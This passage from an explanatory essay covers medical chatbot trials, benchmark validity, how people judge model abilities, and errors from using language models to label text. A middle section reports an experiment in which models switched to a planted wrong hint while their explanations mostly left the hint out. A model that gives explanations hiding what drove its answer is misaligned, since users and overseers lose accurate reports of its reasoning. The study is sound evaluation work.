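| Clearer answers | 70% | 95% | 80% | 53% |
| Clearer answers and better questions | 90% | 95% | 80% | 68% |

A higher exam score mainly improves the middle step, where these models had little left to gain. (The table ignores people who would have recognised the condition without help.)

Doctors ask questions when they have incomplete information. Hua and colleagues tested whether chatbots do the same, using three models from July 2026 chosen to resemble the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases in which an invented patient opens with a vague message and reveals the danger later. One patient begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient later mentions diabetes, a skipped insulin injection and strange breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening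 emergency.

Each model handled each case once without instructions and once with a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice, to correct unsafe plans, and to write a summary for a clinician.

| What the model did | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
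| Asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting patient | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Corrected an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary that the patient could read to a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The instruction changed the order of the conversation, but two of the three models still didn't ask the vomiting patient the most important question. When a patient opened with "chest hurt", all three models started with emergency warnings and questions even without the instruction, so the weakness seems greatest when the opening message sounds harmless. With only four cases, each run once per model and condition, the counts are too small to compare the models. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that early advice is not always dangerous, but a patient who stops reading after the advice about bland food will never reach the questions.

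### Simulated patients

Recruiting people is slow, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. In the Oxford trial, neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how badly people would do with the models, according to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*

A simulated patient usually has the whole case in its prompt and processes every word of a long reply. It may also describe symptoms in the terms that the tested model handles best, particularly if the same model plays both roles. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 powered one version of a triage tool, which judges how urgently a patient needs care. The same model also played that tool's patients and judged the results, although people rated them too.

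Developers can make simulated patients more realistic. In a second set of runs, Hua and colleagues limited theirs to short replies and let it reveal facts mostly when asked. Someone has to compare its conversations with real people's to find out whether it behaves enough like a real patient.

### What the trial leaves open

The participants in the Oxford trial read about an illness they did not have. Real patients know more about their symptoms and can check, for example, whether a pain gets worse when they press on it. They may also be frightened, or play down something serious. Real patients might therefore do better or worse with a chatbot than the participants did. The trial also used only ten scenarios, which cover very little of medicine no matter how many people respond to them.

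The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better with the same participants. But newer systems have done poorly in some tests without real users. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, its recommendation was also much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care, if the patient's family or friends had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The effect is clear, but its size is very uncertain.

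Doctors may benefit more than the public. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions on dermatology questions, and their accuracy improved with a model's help. The researchers did not warn them in the invitation that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong, and the physicians sometimes relied on wrong ones. Physicians are better able than the public to judge a model's suggestions, and these physicians worked from set questions, so they didn't have to decide which symptoms to mention, as a patient would.

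*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a chatbot in a primary care clinic. A feasibility study can show that clinics are able to use such a system, but showing that patients benefit requires a comparison with ordinary care.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into the phenomenon it is about, the task, the metric and the claim that researchers make from the result. For MedQA, the phenomenon might be medical knowledge, the task is answering multiple-choice questions and the metric is the share of right answers. A score of 92% is good evidence that a model knows a lot of medicine, but weak evidence that it helps patients.

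*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two ways to check construct validity by comparing tests. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and this pattern should distinguish them from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Researchers can also check predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts later performance. The Oxford trial shows that medical exam scores poorly predicted what people would achieve with a chatbot.

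Andrew Bean, who led the trial, also led the review behind *Measuring what Matters*. In it, 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Their eight recommendations respond to common faults:

| Recommendation | Fault or risk behind it |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | About 22% gave no definition, and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested |
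| Measure nothing else | 21.1% required special output formats, which a model can get wrong despite knowing the answer |
| Choose representative items | 12.3% used only items that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% did so in part |
| State the limits of reused material | 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources |
| Prepare for contamination | Models may have seen the items in training |
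| Use statistics to compare models | Only 16.0% reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test |
| Analyse the errors | Errors may come from something other than the ability of interest |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Only 53.4% presented any evidence for it |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. These are probably the most serious faults for medical advice, because a benchmark could follow most of the recommendations without involving patients.

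The percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its recommendations are sensible, but Bean and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that follow them better predict real use.

### How people guess what a model can do

Most people ask a chatbot a few questions and decide from the answers what else to trust it with, without ever looking up the model's exam results. Someone whose chatbot explained a blood test well may assume it can also recognise an emergency.

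*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) was an early attempt to measure such inferences. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 standard tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

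For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to the first changed nobody's estimate for the second, so the team trained BERT to find pairs where it would. On new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would revise their estimates with an AUC of 0.81, against 0.60 for a method given only whether the first answer was right. People therefore make these inferences in fairly consistent ways. BERT also predicted that people would be more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

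The trouble is that a model's abilities may not go together as a person's would. Llama-2-70B, for example, correctly calculated an economic quantity but failed a basic arithmetic question. Because of such gaps, a better model can even produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models:

- Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Its user notices this and asks it only arithmetic questions, so every answer is right.
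- Model B can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Its user assumes that it can do all three. If the questions are evenly divided, a third of its answers are wrong.

To see whether this happens with real models, they scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. If b is a person's belief that an answer will be right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for that answer is

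yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α is how many times worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to distrust a right one. A person should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99. The researchers divided the average score by its highest possible value, so a score of 1 means perfect expectations.

At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and the much smaller Alpaca lowest (0.466), but they swapped places at 99%, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and Alpaca at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

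That reversal is weak evidence, because the gap is only 0.013 and comes from 500 sampled pairs, with BERT's estimates standing in for people's beliefs. The same figures are stronger evidence that people's expectations were too high for all eight models, at least in 2024. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions that the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that people would have given it about a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. For Alpaca, the figure is about 61%. People may have learned more about chatbots since 2024, a possibility that Vafa and colleagues raise.

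### Why an explanation need not be the reason

People also judge an answer by its explanation. If a chatbot recommends rest and lists three symptoms that point to a strained muscle, a reader will assume those symptoms led to the recommendation. But the model generates its explanation as text, and the symptoms it lists may not be what determined the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

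Afolabi and colleagues tested this by adding a hint to each of their 100 exam questions, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." In one version of the test, the hint was always wrong. Nothing else in the question had changed, so the hint almost certainly caused any switch to the hinted answer.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Drop in accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
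|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 65 points | 74% | almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 69 points | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 74 points | 85% | almost never |

GPT-5 and Gemini hardly ever mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others did.

The experiment shows that a model's explanation can leave out a decisive influence on its answer. It does not show how strongly a patient's guess would affect the answer. Patients do suggest diagnoses, as in "maybe food poisoning", but they do not write "the correct answer is option B", and a model that obeys such a line may be treating it as an instruction.

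A second test is less convincing. The researchers had each model quote the parts of the question that supported its answer, then deleted those parts one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor might also keep the same answer after losing one. Afolabi and colleagues emphasise that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. GPT-5's correction rate, however, is based on only the eight questions it had got wrong, and average accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

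They also asked five doctors and ten laypeople to rate the models' answers to 30 medical questions that people had posted online. The doctors saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and in how well the answers conveyed urgency. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and about equally. The lay group was very small, with an average age of about 25, but its ratings fit the Oxford trial, where people had trouble separating good advice from bad.

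### Planning a user trial

A trial that measures what people decide covers all these steps at once, from the first message to the reader's trust in the explanation. It needs a control group that uses whatever people would otherwise have used, and enough participants to detect a worthwhile benefit. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is roughly

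n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right decisions in the two groups and each person makes one decision. If 35% of the control group decide correctly, a trial needs about 370 people per group to detect an increase to 45%, and about 1,470 to detect an increase to 40%.

Trials also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Oxford trial appeared in Nature Medicine. A developer could repeat the trial with each major version, keeping the scenarios and procedure fixed but recruiting a new control group each time because people's other sources change too. Between trials, cheap tests like Hua and colleagues' can catch obvious faults, such as advice that comes before any questions. Developers could also check their simulated patients against the conversations recorded in the trials.

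## Measuring emotion and opinion from text: model labels taken as data

Social scientists often have a program label thousands of texts, then analyse the labels as if they were facts about the writers. Although nobody acts on any single label, even a few mistakes can create a false difference between groups or periods if they are more common in one than in another.

*The Emotional Timeline of September 11, 2001* (Back, Küfner and Egloff, 2010), a study of that day's attacks, analysed messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers, small devices that displayed short texts. Mainz University's *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010) reports that the data held 6.4 million words and that expressions of anger were almost ten times as common at the end of the day as at the beginning. The researchers saw the increase in anger as a first insight into the discrimination and confrontational politics that followed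 the attacks.

### Counting words from a list

The study used a dictionary method, which measures an emotion by counting words from a fixed list. Its program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), comes with ready-made lists. The examples in Bit by Bit's *2.3.9 Dirty*, a textbook section on messy data, include "crying" for sadness, "worried" for anxiety, and "hate" and "critical" for anger. For each period of the day, the score is

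anger = 100 × (words on the anger list) / (all words counted)

The pager data was full of technical codes, so the researchers counted only words that LIWC recognised. They averaged the scores over 30-minute windows, according to the teaching page *Emotions in pagers after 9/11*.

Dictionary methods are easy to run, and anyone can see which words produced a score. O'Connor, Bamman and Smith (2011), in *Computational Text Analysis for Social Science*, advise building a word list for each problem where possible, but this takes about as much work as labelling documents. Many researchers therefore reuse an existing list. They can get results without reading any of the texts, so they may not notice that a word has a different meaning in those texts.

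### One pager's error messages

Cynthia Pury, a psychologist at Clemson University, downloaded the same messages to look for signs of courage. She opened them in Excel, with each message on its own line, and soon noticed one that appeared thousands of times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*. It asked for a computer to be rebooted, and LIWC counted each copy as anger because it included the word "CRITICAL", meaning urgent.

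Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, found 16,624 anger words in 280,074 messages. Nearly identical automated messages to a single pager contained 5,974 (35.9%) of those words. The first of these messages arrived at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. about 46 were arriving every five minutes. People sent fewer messages as the day went on, so the automated ones made up a growing share of the total, reaching about 17% in the last five minutes.

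That share is large enough to explain the tenfold rise. Each reboot message contained one anger word, while the other messages sent after the first attack averaged 0.039. The last five minutes would therefore have had about

0.167 × 1 + 0.833 × 0.039 = 0.20

anger words per message, roughly ten times the 0.019 before the attack. (The original study measured anger as a share of words, so the comparison is approximate.)

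Without the reboot messages, the correlation between time of day and anger words per message fell from 0.84 to 0.20. Bit by Bit states that most of the apparently angry messages came from this pager and that the rise vanished completely without it. In Pury's figures, however, anger words were still about twice as common after the first attack as before it, though they showed no significant upward trend from then on (r = 0.08).

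According to Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, the original researchers conceded the point four days after Pury's comment appeared and said they had not anticipated the automated messages. They published their reply as *Automatic or the people?* (Back, Küfner and Egloff, 2011). *Bit by Bit* cites both their reanalysis and Pury's as showing that the steady rise disappears.

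### Negative words in company filings

Word lists can also mislabel text when people use a word in another sense, and removing automated messages does not fix this. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) examined annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. It found that almost three quarters of the words that the general-purpose Harvard dictionary counted as negative were not normally negative in finance, including "tax", "cost", "capital" and "liability". The dictionary would therefore score "The company's tax liability rose with the cost of capital" as 40% negative, because it lists four of the ten words as negative.

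The Harvard list also includes "crude", "mine" and "cancer", which oil producers, mining companies and drug makers use to describe their business. Because these words are more common in some industries' reports than in others, they can distort comparisons between companies, which they would not do if they raised every score by the same amount. Researchers comparing industries could mistake subject matter for pessimism. Loughran and McDonald therefore made new lists from the vocabulary of the filings.

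A new word list still cannot distinguish two uses of the same word within one collection. Hunter and Grant conclude in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective for the analysis of large online datasets* that LIWC needs considerable manual analysis to be accurate in forensic and security work, which removes much of its speed advantage.

### Language models as annotators

A language model can use the rest of a message to work out what "critical" means. A researcher describes the categories in a prompt, gives the model one text at a time and records its labels. The method needs no word list or training examples, and many researchers have adopted it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers that tested the method or gave advice on it. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under certain conditions, and 48 of those disregarded the need to validate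 the model's labels.

The team then tested how often model labels lead to the wrong scientific conclusion. It collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets. One task, for example, was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. For each task, 18 models labelled the same texts using at least five prompts, which produced 13 million labels.

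The researchers next wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, using logistic regression and the usual 5% significance level. They counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

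| Source of labels | Found a difference where human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Found the opposite difference | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column of percentages covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover the rest. The overall figure gives both sets equal weight, so 31% is the error rate for a researcher whose hypotheses are right half the time. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses were right, GPT-4o's labels would produce about 305 significant results, of which only 64 would be correct. As with a detector of machine-written text, the share of positive results that are correct depends on the base rate.

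Even when a model found the right difference, it often got the size wrong. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% of them were within 10% of the value from human labels.

These error rates should be read with some caution. Baumann and colleagues count an error if the p-value is 0.049 with human labels and 0.051 with a model's, although the two results are almost the same. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, where the rate of false differences approached 70%, but they also occurred far from it. They report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. They had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so ordinary collections probably contain more difficult texts. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

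A dishonest researcher could produce wrong results much more often by trying many settings and reporting only one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. These figures assume a choice among at least 90 combinations per task, but even with only the seven best models, false differences were possible in 69.7% of cases. Publishing the choice of model and prompts before the analysis would make such selective reporting harder.

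### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Larger models made fewer errors, but the gains shrank as size increased. Llama's error rate fell by almost 14 percentage points between the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, and by only 5 more at 70 billion. Examples in the prompt and detailed instructions helped slightly. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict whether a model's labels would lead to the right conclusion.

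Higher F1 generally went with fewer wrong conclusions, but with large exceptions. On one task about essays, some labels with an F1 of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues attribute 7.7% of the variation that their statistical model explained to F1 and less than 1% to the style of the prompt. But the model explained only 15% of the total variation, so these shares cannot be used to predict whether a particular study will go wrong.

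### How accurate labels produce a false difference

Suppose a researcher compares anger in 1,000 posts by younger writers and 1,000 by older ones. In each group, 200 posts are really angry. The model misses some younger writers' anger because of unfamiliar slang, and mistakes some older writers' bluntness for anger:

| | Angry posts missed | Calm posts flagged | Total flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
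| Younger writers | 40 | 0 | 160 (16%) | 96% |
| Older writers | 0 | 40 | 240 (24%) | 96% |

The labels are 96% accurate in both groups, yet they show an 8-point difference where none exists. In a standard significance test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance would be less than 1 in 100,000. With only 100 posts per group, the same gap would not be significant, so collecting more posts makes the false finding look more certain.

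In general, if a share p of a group's posts is angry, and the model finds a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest,

measured share = rp + f(1 − p)

If r and f are the same in both groups, the measured difference between groups A and B is

(r − f) × (p_A − p_B)

With r at 80% and f at 10%, a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 7. If both groups have the same error rates and r is larger than f, errors can hide a real difference but cannot create or reverse one. Errors can create or reverse a difference when their rates differ between the groups, as they did between morning and evening in the pager study. The toxicity classifiers that wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English more often would likewise have exaggerated any difference in rudeness between dialects.

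### Correcting the estimate with a hand-labelled sample

Researchers can estimate a model's average error by having people label a random sample of the same texts. They then add that error back:

estimate = model's mean over all texts + mean of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 30% of 100,000 posts as angry. In a random sample of 500 of those posts, the model labels 28% as angry and people label 22% as angry. The model's share is 6 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all posts is 30% − 6% = 24%.

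The human figure of 22% is also a valid estimate, but it uses no information from the other 99,500 posts. The model labeled 28% of the sample as angry, against 30% of the whole collection, which suggests the sample happened to be slightly calmer. The correction adds this 2-point difference to the human figure, giving the same 24%.

Two methods from 2023, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning (DSL), extend this idea to other statistics, including regressions. DSL gives every text a corrected value. For a text that nobody checked, this is the model's label f. For a text that a person labelled y, it is

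f + (y − f) / π

where π is the text's chance of being chosen for the sample. Here π is 500/100,000, or 0.005. A post that the model called angry (1) and a person called calm (0) gets the value 1 − 1/0.005 = −199. That number means nothing for one post, but the average of all 100,000 values is the corrected estimate, and researchers can use the values in a regression in place of the original labels.

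### What the correction costs

The model's estimate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of only about 0.3 percentage points because it covers 100,000 posts. This margin doesn't account for the labelling errors that make the estimate wrong. After correction, the margin depends mainly on the number of hand-labelled posts, here 500, and on how often the model's labels for them differ from the human labels.

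Suppose they disagree on 50 posts, 40 that only the model called angry and 10 that only people did. The margin is then approximately

1.96 × √( (0.10 − 0.06²) / 500 ) = 2.7 points

Here 0.10 is the share of disagreements and 0.06 is the average error. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of 3.6 points, and people would have to label nearly 900 posts to match the corrected estimate's precision.

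A worse model can make the corrected estimate less precise than human labels alone. Some versions therefore give the model a weight λ:

estimate = human mean in the sample + λ × (model's mean over all texts − model's mean in the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the full correction above, and a λ of 0 ignores the model. Choosing λ to minimise the margin gives about 0.69 for the model in the example and 0.29 for a worse one that disagrees with people on 130 posts:

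| Disagreements in 500 posts | Human labels only | Full correction | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±3.6 points | ±2.7 points | ±2.4 points |
| 130 | ±3.6 points | ±4.4 points | ±3.4 points |

Comparing two groups takes more labels, because each group needs its own correction. With 250 hand-labelled posts per group and the better model, the difference between groups still has a margin of error of about 5.4 points after the full correction, so a real difference of 4 points would usually go undetected.

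Baumann and colleagues observed this drawback when they tested DSL and confidence-driven inference (CDI), which tunes the weight on the model's labels and has people check more of the texts where the model is likely to be wrong. With 100 human labels, CDI reduced the rate of false differences to about the intended 5%. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available, without any correction, left the rate at 30% to 38%. But the correction methods missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points.

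Human labels alone did best overall, with an error rate of about 20% when researchers used 1,000 of them. Baumann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to prioritise human labelling over more elaborate uses of models. This is sound advice for collections like theirs, but they used at most 10,000 texts per task, which limited how much the model's labels could add to 1,000 human ones. The result may not hold for a collection of a million texts. Their finding that 100 human labels keep false differences to around 10% is also less impressive given that random labels kept them to 8%.

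### What the human labels must be like

The correction treats the human labels as the truth. It estimates the result that the same people would have reached by labelling every text, so any mistakes they make, such as misreading a dialect, carry over into the corrected estimate. If they disagree with one another, someone has to decide whose labels to treat as correct.

The sample also has to be random, or at least chosen with known probabilities. Researchers may deliberately check more of the texts on which a model reports low confidence, but they must then weight each text by 1/π, where π is its probability of being chosen, as DSL does. Weighting cannot correct for texts that had no chance of being chosen, because the sample contains no information about the model's errors on them.

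A random sample of 500 pager messages would have included about 11 of the reboot messages, so anyone labelling the sample by hand would probably have noticed them. But a single correction for the whole day would have lowered the anger score equally at every hour, so the false rise would have remained. To remove it, the researchers would have needed a separate sample from each part of the day.
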